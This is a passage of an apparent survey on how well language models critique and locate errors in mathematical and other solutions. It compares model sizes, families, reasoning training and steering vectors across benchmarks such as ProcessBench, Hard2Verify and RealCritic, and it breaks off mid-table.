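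The small Coder and Math models instead accept almost everything, so in these families larger models do find more errors. The three Coder models, from smallest to largest, find 4%, 24% and 41% of flawed solutions. Small models can therefore be poor critics in two opposite ways, by objecting too much or too little, which call for different remedies. A user could ask a second model to confirm the objections of a critic that objects too much, but this does not help if the critic never objects.

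Part of the gap between small and large models comes from majority voting, which selects a model's most common answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 23.3 with one attempt to 10.9 with eight votes, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from 66.1 to 74.9. Averaged over the benchmark, voting widens the gap between the two models from 30 points to 48.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's one-attempt score of 0.1 probably does not measure critique skill. With a single attempt, the model located no errors on GSM8K and accepted only 20.2% of the flawless solutions, although with voting it accepted all of them. A model that really objected to 80% of flawless solutions should have located a few of the real errors too. More likely, it often failed to give a usable answer in the format the prompt required, and voting over eight attempts made up for those failures.

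Qwen2.5 is the only one of these families with four sizes, and its scores do not rise steadily with size. The 32B model scored lower than the 14B model because it located fewer errors (34% versus 38%), although it accepted many more flawless solutions. A simple average of the two accuracies would put the 32B model ahead, about 65 to 61. The benchmark has only two sizes each for Llama and Qwen2, the larger roughly nine or ten times the size of the smaller, which is too few to show whether the improvement between them was sudden or gradual.

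### How an all-or-nothing score makes progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent cases of emergence come from the researchers' choice of metric. A score that gives credit only when a whole answer is right can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even while the chance of getting each part right climbs steadily. The paper covers language-model abilities in general, but its account of all-or-nothing scoring fits error localisation very well.

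To get credit for a flawless solution with n steps, a critic must accept all n of them. To get credit for a flawed one whose first error is at step k (counting from zero), it must accept the k steps before the error and then reject step k. Suppose that it judges each step correctly with probability p, and that its judgments of different steps are independent. Then

chance of accepting a flawless solution = pⁿ,

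chance of locating the first error = p^(k + 1).

Take eight-step solutions in which the first error, if there is one, always comes at the fourth step. The flawless ones then need eight correct judgments in a row and the flawed ones need four:

| Steps judged correctly | Error located | Flawless solution accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.0% | 1.7% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 9.3 |
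| 80% | 41.0% | 16.8% | 23.8 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 52.0 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 73.1 |

Raising the share of steps a model judges correctly from 60% to 70% adds about 6 points to the balanced F1, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 28. A series of models that got steadily better at judging steps would therefore look incompetent for a while and then seem to acquire the skill. The harmonic mean strengthens this effect because low accuracy on flawless solutions pulls the score down.

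Running the same arithmetic backwards gives a rough estimate of how much of the jump on ProcessBench the metric can explain. With voting, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 33.2% of the error-free GSM8K solutions and Qwen2.5-14B accepted 94.8%. These solutions average 5.1 steps, which implies that the smaller model accepted about 81% of sound steps and the larger about 99%. An 18-point difference per step became a 62-point difference per solution. With one attempt instead of eight votes, the 7B model accepted 66.3% of the solutions and the 14B model 93.8%, so much of the apparent jump was due to the scoring and the voting together.

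The metric explains less for Llama-3.1, because the 8B and 70B models differ greatly even per step. The 8B model accepted 6.2% of flawless GSM8K solutions, which implies that it accepted about 58% of sound steps. The 70B model accepted 89.6% of the solutions, which implies about 98% of steps. These estimates are crude, since solutions vary in length and a critic's judgments of neighbouring steps are surely not independent. But they do account for why Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 1.5% of flawless solutions on OlympiadBench, a quarter of its rate on GSM8K. The solutions there are longer, and the implied rate per step is about 62%, much the same as on GSM8K.

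The jump still matters in practice. Someone who wants a critic to approve finished proofs needs it to get every step right, so one that manages 80% of steps is a poor tool. The metric matters for the claim that something new appears in large models, because researchers can forecast a gradual improvement from smaller models but not a true threshold.

The difficulty of the problems also affects whether critique skill seems to appear suddenly. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, judged one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and logic problems. It measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and compared critics' accuracy with their own solving skill, which is related to size but not the same thing. Accuracy rose in a straight line with solving skill on problems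 of medium difficulty. On easy problems it had levelled off, so greater solving skill added little. Accuracy showed something like a threshold only on hard problems. One would therefore expect critique skill to look emergent on a benchmark made up of hard items, such as Google CriticBench.

### Graded scores in CriticEval

If all-or-nothing scoring creates much of the apparent threshold, scores with partial credit should rise more evenly. CriticEval allows a test of this with GPT-4's marks for written critiques. The benchmark also compares the quality scores that a critic assigns to answers with the scores people gave, by rank correlation, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and negative values mean the critic ranks answers the wrong way round. In the first version of their paper, Lan and colleagues report several series:

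| Model | Mark for written work (1–10) | Agreement with human scores (−100 to 100) | Comparisons right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 4.63 | −8.1 | 5.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 5.35 | 14.3 | 15.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 6.01 | 42.6 | 44.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.22 | 20.8 | 5.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.71 | 30.6 | 22.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.06 | 32.8 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.37 | 8.3 | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 5.84 | 42.1 | 45.6% |
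| InternLM2-7B | 5.66 | 49.1 | 23.8% |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.20 | 58.6 | 44.7% |

The scores in the first column, which average feedback, comparisons and corrections, rise with size in every series without a sudden jump. The three Qwen models, for example, gain about 0.7 points at each step up in size. Lan and colleagues conclude that critique ability improves steadily with the number of parameters. Their overall score for the tasks that don't need marking by GPT-4 rises from 34.87 to 41.58 and then to 58.48 across the same three models.

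That overall score changes more smoothly with model size than the skills it combines. To combine the four tasks, the researchers convert each correlation to a scale from 0 to 100, so a critic whose scores are unrelated to people's still gets 50 for that part. Qwen-7B's 34.87 therefore comes largely from points for correlations near zero. On the plain quality scores, it showed no sign of skill, while Qwen-14B showed a little and Qwen-72B a fair amount.

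Not every small model does well under graded scoring, but the size at which critique skill appears varies greatly between model families. InternLM2-7B, from a Shanghai laboratory, agreed with human scores slightly better than Qwen-72B did, with about a tenth of the parameters. A limit on what 7 billion parameters can do therefore cannot explain why Qwen-7B stayed near zero.

All-or-nothing scoring also affects the comparison column. A critic gets credit only if it prefers the better answer both when that answer comes first and when it comes second. Random guessing would succeed in 25% of cases, and all four of the 7B models did worse. A model that has some ability to recognize the better answer can still score below 25% if it tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, as language models often do, because its choice will then change with the order. The low scores for small models partly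 reflect this bias.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models discussed so far date from 2023 and 2024. Newer small models are much better critics, although researchers have also moved to harder tests. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts graded all 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions kept for the benchmark, and counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake.

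The critics had three tasks: naming the first wrong step (as on ProcessBench), judging every step, and judging the whole solution, which counts as wrong if any step is wrong. The scores are balanced F1.

| Model | First wrong step | Every step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 22.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.9 | 47.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 53.5 | 72.5 |
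| Qwen3-14B | 37.3 | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.5 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.8 | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 70.9 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 |

Qwen3-8B scored twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B at locating first errors, although Qwen2.5-72B is nine times larger and one generation older. In judging whole solutions, Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 61.1% for Qwen2.5-72B and 50% for guessing. Even if 8 billion parameters were too few for critique in 2023, by 2025 a model of that size could judge the work of leading models much better than chance.

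The Qwen2.5 results show why a single benchmark is not enough to determine the size at which critique skill appears. On ProcessBench, the scores of three Qwen2.5 models rise from 32.6 at 7B to 61.2 at 72B, which suggests that size matters a lot. On Hard2Verify, the same models score between 16 and 19 at identifying the first wrong step, and size seems not to matter. Llama-3.3-70B scores 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify is too hard for the whole Qwen2.5 family, including the large models, so its results alone could suggest that critique skill has not emerged even at 70 billion parameters.

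Critique skill does not rise steadily with size within Qwen3 either. The 32B model did worse than the 8B on all three tasks. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy and balanced F1, from which one can calculate a critic's separate accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. For naming the first wrong step, the two accuracies are about 24% and 83% for Qwen3-14B, and about 16% and 88% for Qwen3-32B. The averages do not show which figure is which, but the researchers found that weaker critics mark nearly every step as correct, so the lower figure is almost certainly the one for flawed solutions. Like Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench, Qwen3-32B seems to have fallen behind because it missed more errors.

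Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so their size can be measured in two ways. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion. The two tie at naming the first wrong step, and the larger one has a modest lead on the other tasks. Among OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the 120B version leads the smaller one by 15 points at naming the first wrong step but only matches it on whole solutions, so the extra parameters seem to help with locating the exact step.

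Size also matters less than one might expect for process reward models. On ProcessBench, Skywork's model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.4 and its 7B model averaged 42.1. Even the 1.5B model scored higher than several general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Hard2Verify, the 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored higher than the 7B version at identifying the first wrong step (37.3 to 32.5) but lower at judging every step (35.5 to 42.4).

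The smallest recent general models with published results of this kind have about 4 billion parameters. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether critics can judge the steps of AI agents that use tools, and it includes Qwen3 at 4B and 8B. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first. Answering directly, the 4B model identified the first error with 38.9% accuracy and the 8B model with about 40.7%. With reasoning turned on, the figures were 44.1% and 46.0%. Doubling the size raised accuracy by about two points in either mode, while reasoning raised it by about five points at either size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of the 4B model, reached 44.4%, which is higher than the original 8B model scored when answering directly.

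These results make it hard to defend a fixed size threshold for critique skill, whether it is set at 13 billion parameters or only described as "large". Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters can now do critique tasks that most models of any size failed in 2023. Within a family, larger models still tend to be better critics, particularly at locating errors, but the gain is uneven, and one generation of training can matter more than a ninefold difference in size.

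## Differences between model families and training methods at similar size

Zheng and colleagues tested six general models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on ProcessBench and found balanced F1 scores ranging from 29.1 to 61.2. Size cannot explain this 32-point gap. Newer training data, fine-tuning for chat and training to reason at length could all contribute, but published comparisons rarely vary just one of these.

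### Newer versions of the same model

Meta's 70B model scored 29.1 in its Llama 3 version, 52.7 in Llama 3.1 and 58.0 in Llama 3.3. The first gain came from locating the error in 41% of flawed solutions, up from 18%, although Llama 3.1 also rejected about a quarter of the flawless ones, up from 7%. Llama 3.3 located slightly more errors (44%) and rejected only 6% of flawless solutions. These scores use a vote over eight attempts. With one attempt, they are 36.7, 44.2 and 55.1, and the second gain is larger than the first.

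Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.2, up from 49.8 for Qwen2-72B, mostly because it wrongly flagged fewer error-free solutions. The share of error-free solutions accepted rose from 66% to 93%, while the share of errors located rose from 40% to 46%.

A newer version is not always a better critic. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the older Llama-3-8B with one attempt (14.1 to 7.7) but lower with eight votes (5.1 to 11.1). The results of specialised training are also mixed. Alibaba's Coder models, which are versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training on programming, scored far below the general models at 7 billion parameters (6.7 to 32.6) and 14 billion (37.8 to 52.2), but above them at 32 billion (56.1 to 49.3). These differences show that training matters, but the companies changed too many things between models to tell which part of it is responsible.

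### Base and chat versions of LLaMA-2

The Tsinghua CriticBench allows a narrower comparison, because it includes LLaMA-2 in base and chat versions at three sizes. Meta made the chat versions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. The chat version had a higher error F1 than the base version at every size when the prompt included worked examples, by 1.0 points at 7B, 15.3 at 13B and 7.4 at 70B.

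Lin and colleagues conclude that RLHF models consistently beat base models at both critique and correction. Their correction scores support this only in part:

| Share of answers right after correction | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Chat | 38.5% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| Base, changing only wrong answers | 51.0% | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Chat, changing only wrong answers | 51.9% | 52.3% | 55.7% |

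In the ordinary set-up, the chat models did worse than the base models at all three sizes. Both scored below the 48.4% accuracy of the original answers. The chat models beat the base models only when the researchers applied corrections just to the wrong answers, by at most 1.5 points.

If a model corrects wrong answers equally well in both set-ups, the difference between its two scores is the share of answers it changed from right to wrong. That share is 5 to 9 points for the base models and 11 to 13 points for the chat models. The chat models may therefore have just objected more often, which would also raise their error F1, since a critic that rejects every answer scores 68.1 on that metric. Without separate precision and recall figures, it is unclear how much of their lead in critique reflects better judgment.

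Instruction tuning, or further training to follow instructions, can lower a model's critique score as well as raise it. The base version of Mixtral-8×7B scored 64.0 with worked examples and the instruction-tuned version scored 53.7, although the tuned version was slightly better at solving the problems and correcting answers.

### Reasoning models on ProcessBench

The differences are larger between conventional models and reasoning models. QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 49.3 for the conventional Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, compared with 61.9 for its conventional GPT-4o. Averages over the four parts of the benchmark show where the gains came from:

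| Model | Attempts per solution | Flawed: error located | Flawless: accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8, majority vote | 34% | 96% | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 8, majority vote | 69% | 74% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 54% | 73% | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 1 | 82% | 95% | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues note that QwQ's performance is more balanced between flawed and flawless solutions. It located twice as many errors as Qwen2.5-32B, but it also wrongly rejected 26% of flawless solutions, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-32B. However, o1-mini located more than twice as many errors as Qwen2.5-32B and accepted flawless solutions about as often, which shows that a critic can find more errors without wrongly rejecting many more flawless solutions.

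The researchers also suggest that general models beat process reward models on this task because general models can think before they judge a step, while process reward models score steps directly. This explanation extends naturally to reasoning models. As an example, the researchers print QwQ's critique of the cosine problem, in which the solution relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ goes through several related identities without reaching a conclusion. It then tries θ = 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and correctly places the error in step 2.

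The conventional models could also reason before answering, since every critic was prompted to review the solution paragraph by paragraph first. Reasoning training probably adds a habit of analyzing at greater length and checking doubtful claims, as QwQ did with the 30° example. A single critique cannot show how much of QwQ's higher score comes from this habit.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and o1-mini, so they may differ in size. QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B have the same number of parameters, but their training differed in more than the length of the reasoning, and a model that writes more uses more computation per answer.

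QwQ also gained a lot from voting. With greedy decoding, its lead over Qwen2.5-32B shrinks from 22 points to 4 (49.1 against 45.2). However, greedy decoding may understate the ability of reasoning models. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that it can send such models into repetitive loops on hard tasks. Loops would fit QwQ's results, because its accuracy fell on both flawed solutions (from 69% to 50%) and flawless ones (from 74% to 49%). If QwQ had only become stricter or more lenient, its accuracy would have risen on one of the two.

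Phan and colleagues also tested three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on reasoning generated by its large model R1. They used the original ProcessBench prompt but added some randomness to the models' choice of words, as DeepSeek recommends. The table compares the results with one-attempt scores for conventional models of the same size and family.

| Size and family | Conventional model | R1-distilled model |
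|---|---|---|
| 8B, Llama | 14.1 | 41.2 |
| 14B, Qwen | 50.5 | 73.1 |
| 32B, Qwen | 45.2 | 77.3 |

QwQ's advantage is unlikely to have come only from its eight attempts, since there were gains of 23 to 32 points without majority voting. However, the table combines runs by two research groups, and R1's reasoning also gave the distilled models extra examples of solved problems. Oddly, the 8B model scored 46.6 on the two Olympiad-level parts but only 41.2 on the whole benchmark, so it must have done worse on the easier problems.

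The smallest reasoning model in the study, Qwen3-4B, had the highest score at 80.3, three points above the 32B distilled model and 39 above the 8B one. Models with reasoning training can therefore still differ greatly as critics.

Turning reasoning on within a single model is a cleaner test. It raised Qwen3's accuracy on AgentProcessBench by only about five points. That benchmark covers agents' steps rather than mathematics, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the small gain leaves open the possibility that much of the gap between conventional and reasoning models comes from what they learned in training, not just from thinking longer about each solution.

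### Correcting other models' solutions

RealCritic scores the corrected answer, so it tests whether reasoning models' advantage in naming errors extends to fixing them. The table gives the scores that Tang and colleagues report for six critics on other models' solutions. A critic that approved every solution would score about 50.

| Model | Average of eight sets | MATH | OlympiadBench | MMLU-STEM | GPQA |
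|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 85.1 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 44.7 |
| Mistral Large | 61.0 | 69.0 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 58.7 | 73.1 | 53.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2 | 71.6 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 26.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 55.8 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 30.5 |

o1-mini leads, but only by 4.6 points over Mistral Large. About two-thirds of that lead comes from two sets of competition problems, MATH and OlympiadBench. On the set of college mathematics problems, on Minerva Math and on the school science questions of ARC, o1-mini was within a point of the best conventional model or level with it. The three conventional models with 70 to 72 billion parameters were within three points of one another on average, so the choice of family mattered less here than on ProcessBench.

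As a critic on MATH, o1-mini scored 12 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-72B, even though Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved more of the problems directly (86.9% to 81.3%). Solving skill therefore does not explain o1-mini's lead.

All six models scored below 50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so keeping the original solutions would have given better results. The losses ranged from 5.3 points for o1-mini to 23.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. With only 190 solutions in the set, the margin of error is about seven points, so chance could explain the small losses of o1-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, but not the large ones. Four of the six models also had losses on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, while o1-mini and Mistral Large gained a little.

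The test settings may have favoured o1-mini. It ran on OpenAI's default settings, whereas the other five models had to fit the critique and the corrected solution into 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). That limit may have cut off some long corrections, particularly on Olympiad problems.

Tang and colleagues also let the critics revise their work over several rounds. o1-mini kept most of its improvement and Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, but LLaMA-3.1-70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-Math-72B got steadily worse. More rounds therefore did not make up for a lack of reasoning training.

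### An internal direction linked to critique

Phan and colleagues studied the internals of reasoning models to find the source of their critique skill. They first inserted arithmetic mistakes into the models' reasoning. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a passage, written by GPT-5, that gave 3 + 4 as 6. The 32B distilled model continued from this passage and concluded that she earns $20. But in its final answer it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

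On grade-school problems with a planted mistake, the three distilled models reached the right final answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 77% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 20% of cases, but in another 43% it had already corrected the mistake openly in its reasoning. Without planted mistakes, no model reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in more than 2% of cases.

The researchers then compared two runs on each of 1,000 training questions. One had sound reasoning and a right answer, and the other had a planted mistake, a wrong conclusion and a right answer. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the final answer and subtracted one run from the other:

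v = average over questions of (h_recovered − h_ordinary),

where h_recovered comes from the run with the planted mistake and h_ordinary from the run without one. They call v the critique vector. To strengthen or weaken whatever it represents, they added a multiple of it to the activations of one layer while the model was working:

h_new = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the state in which it recovered from mistakes, and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers chose the layer where the two pushes most affected accuracy on training problems.

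To check what the vector represents, the researchers looked at which words it makes more likely. For Qwen3-4B these included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", and for the 32B distilled model they included "Wait" and "however". These words are consistent with the vector representing critique, although they also appear when a model hesitates for no good reason.

The vector changed how well the models found errors on ProcessBench, as the F1 scores show:

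| Model | α = −1 | Unchanged | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.4 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 39.2 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 71.3 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 74.0 | 77.3 | 79.6 |

Phan and colleagues report that strengthening the vector raised accuracy on flawed solutions by 5%, but F1 by only a little over two points. For Qwen3-4B, extra false alarms offset part of the gain. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of flawed and sound solutions to logic and arithmetic tasks, F1 rose by 1.2 to 7.5 points. In one of these tasks, the 32B model accepted 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 even after double-checking it, but found the correct total of 29 when the vector was strengthened.

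The effect is more notable for its consistency than its size. All four models improved on both benchmarks when α was 1 and got worse when it was −1, whereas steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had small effects in no consistent direction. The vector also need not come from grade-school problems. One made from competition problems raised the 32B model's F1 on Olympiad-level solutions by 5 points at α = 0.4 but only 1.3 points at α = 1, and lowered it by 27 points at α = −1, so steering seems to impair critique skill much more easily than it improves it.

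It is less certain that the vector represents error detection. A model that writes 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer may have noticed the mistake, or it may have done the sum again. The researchers tried to prevent the model from solving the problem afresh by hiding the question, and the two larger distilled models still recovered in more than 60% of grade-school cases. But the flawed reasoning in their example repeats all the numbers needed, so the model could redo the sum without seeing the question. The ProcessBench gains could also come partly from the model objecting more often, since about 65% of the benchmark's solutions contain an error. That cannot explain the gains entirely, because the model must also name the right step.

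### Standings on easier and harder mathematics

The easiest part of ProcessBench, solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, already had little room for improvement in 2024, when o1-mini scored 93.2 on it. The same model scored 88.9 on MATH, 87.2 on OlympiadBench and 82.4 on Omni-MATH. Its lead over GPT-4o grew from 14 points on GSM8K to 36 on OlympiadBench and 29 on Omni-MATH. QwQ's lead over Qwen2.5-32B was similar on all three, at 22 points on GSM8K, 18 on OlympiadBench and 23 on Omni-MATH.

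Hard2Verify leaves the strongest models more room to improve. Pandit and colleagues count 78.5% of its items as open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench, so a critic can rarely judge a solution by checking its final answer. The table shows balanced F1 scores from October 2025 for models not covered in the size comparison. The leading companies have since released newer models.

| Model | First wrong step | Every step | Whole solution |
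|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.0 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| o4-mini | 57.6 | 68.1 | 81.7 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 62.3 | 72.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 43.1 | 54.7 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 | 73.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.4 | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 33.6 |
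| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.8 | 29.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 | 28.2 |

GPT-5 scored close to 90 at judging whole solutions but much lower at naming the first wrong step. The best open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scored 60.6 on that task, about the same as GPT-5-mini. The benchmark has only 200 solutions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Reasoning models mostly kept their lead on this harder material. Among the larger conventional models, Kimi K2 was best at identifying the first wrong step, with a score of 31.4, but nearly all the reasoning models beat it, with Qwen3-32B an exception at 26.8. GLM-4.5-Air, which offers both modes, scored 17.8. The gap was also wide between models of similar size. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 43.1, compared with 16.4 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B.

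Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional critic, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, where it accepted 94% of flawless solutions and located the error in 44% of flawed ones. If it erred towards acceptance on the harder proofs, like the other weak critics, its balanced accuracy and balanced F1 imply that it accepted about 98% of flawless solutions there but located the error in only 1% of flawed ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 located about 12% of the errors.

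The ranking of the reasoning models depends partly on the scoring rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly equal balanced accuracy at identifying the first wrong step (52.5% and 53.5%). But Gemini scored 13 points higher on balanced F1 because it did equally well on flawed and flawless solutions, whereas Claude's accuracy was about 26% on flawed solutions and 81% on flawless ones.

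## How closely critique skill follows solving skill

If solving skill fully determined critique skill, the best solver would also be the best critic, and there would be no need to test critics separately. How close the link is depends on whether one compares different models or one model's results on different problems. Models that solve more problems may be better critics on average, but a given model may not critique best on the problems it can solve. Even a close link would not show that training a model to solve problems also makes it a better critic.

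### Better solvers are usually better critics

Lin and colleagues had each model answer the questions in the Tsinghua CriticBench and then judge the benchmark's fixed set of answers. They report that critique skill rises linearly with solving skill, at nearly the same rate, even though the models' training had focused on producing answers. The table lists the 15 general models in order of solving skill. The critique scores come from the prompt with worked examples.

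| Model | Questions solved | Error F1 as critic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.7% | 41.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.0% | 40.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B chat | 34.2% | 42.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 39.4% | 32.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 39.6% | 46.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 41.7% | 47.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.3% | 51.8 |
| Phi-2 | 45.2% | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 55.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 51.5% | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.5% | 52.5 |
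| Mixtral-8×7B | 58.4% | 64.0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, instruction-tuned | 60.0% | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 86.0 |

Across these 15 models, the correlation between solving and critique scores is about 0.80. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a perfect rising line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they lie on a perfect falling line. GPT-4 raises this figure a lot because it is far ahead on both measures, and without it the correlation drops to 0.67. Much of the remaining scatter comes from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. With both models removed, the correlation is 0.82.

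The claim that the two skills improve at nearly the same rate also depends on including GPT-4. On the best-fitting line, each extra point of solving accuracy goes with about 0.9 points of error F1, but only 0.7 without GPT-4.

The correlation between critique skill and solving skill also depends on the prompt. Across the ten models tested with all three prompts, the correlation is 0.79 with worked examples, 0.75 when the prompt asks for an analysis and a verdict, and 0.61 when it asks only for a verdict. Without examples, some of these models hardly ever flagged an error, which may explain the weaker correlation.

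Correction follows solving skill at least as closely as critique does. Lin and colleagues write that the linear relation between correction and solving is not prominent, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.87 when models are given worked examples. This makes sense, since a corrected answer only counts if it is right. Correction improves more slowly, though, by about half a point for each point of solving accuracy, and most of the models' corrected answers were worse than the answers they were given.

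RealCritic seems to contradict the evidence that critique skill follows solving skill. Tang and colleagues tested six models on solving problems directly and on correcting other models' solutions. Across the six models, average scores on the two tasks over eight problem sets had a correlation of only 0.03. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was the best solver, at 67.6%, but came third at correction. OpenAI's o1-mini was best at correction, at 65.6%, but solved only 59.3% of the problems directly.

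Six models are too few to show that the two skills are unrelated. A rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.03 runs from about −0.80 to 0.82, which includes the Tsinghua correlation. The six models also had similar solving skill, with averages from 56.0% to 67.6%, whereas the Tsinghua models ranged from 31.7% to 74.3%. Within such a narrow range, other differences in training can easily hide the effect of solving skill on critique skill.

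The correlation between solving and critique skill across the six models depends heavily on two oddly low solving scores for o1-mini. It solved 20.1% of the college mathematics problems, while the other five models solved 40% to 46%, and 68.1% of the school science questions in ARC, while the others solved at least 86%. When it reviewed its own solutions, it reached 44.1% and 87.5%. The low scores probably understate the ability of such a strong model, and some of its direct answers may have been marked wrong for their format. Replacing the two direct scores with the reviewed ones raises its solving average to 64.7% and the correlation from 0.03 to 0.44.

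Individual sets in RealCritic also show a clearer relation than the average does. The correlation is 0.84 on OlympiadBench, 0.68 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and 0.60 on MATH. Each figure is still based on six models, but they fit the Tsinghua result much better than the average's 0.03 does.

### Good solvers that are poor critics

Phi-2 is the clearest exception in the Tsinghua data. It solved 45.2% of the questions, between Vicuna-33B and Mistral-7B, but its error F1 of 25.8 is less than half of Mistral's and the lowest of all 15 models. It scored 39.0 and 24.6 with the other two prompts, also below the guessing baseline of 50.8.

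Lin and colleagues suggest that its training data is the cause. Microsoft trained the Phi models on selected web pages and on textbooks and exercises written with GPT-3.5, mainly to teach reasoning, language understanding and knowledge. This material contains many worked solutions but presumably few critiques of them.

The scores also allow a closer look at how Phi-2 failed. Error F1 can be written as

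error F1 = 2 × justified objections / (all objections + all wrong answers).

The coding part of the benchmark has 464 programs, 292 of them wrong, and Phi-2 scored 12.14 on it. That score fits Phi-2 calling 21 programs wrong and being right about 19 of them. The other whole-number solutions would make its objections less reliable than random ones. So Phi-2 was probably right about 90% of the time when it called a program wrong, but it caught only 7% of the wrong programs. It solved 50.2% of the coding problems itself, the fourth-best result of the 15 models. Its low critique score on coding seems to come more from rarely calling programs wrong than from being unable to tell good programs from bad ones.

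The Qwen2.5-Math models are a more puzzling exception, because Alibaba trained them specifically for mathematics and they still find fewer errors in mathematical solutions than the general models of the same size. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues measured a balanced F1 of 45.5 for the 72B Math model and 61.2 for the general one, and the 7B pair showed a similar gap. RealCritic has solving and correction scores for the 72B pair, which makes a fuller comparison possible:

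| Task | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving MATH problems | 86.9% | 82.5% |
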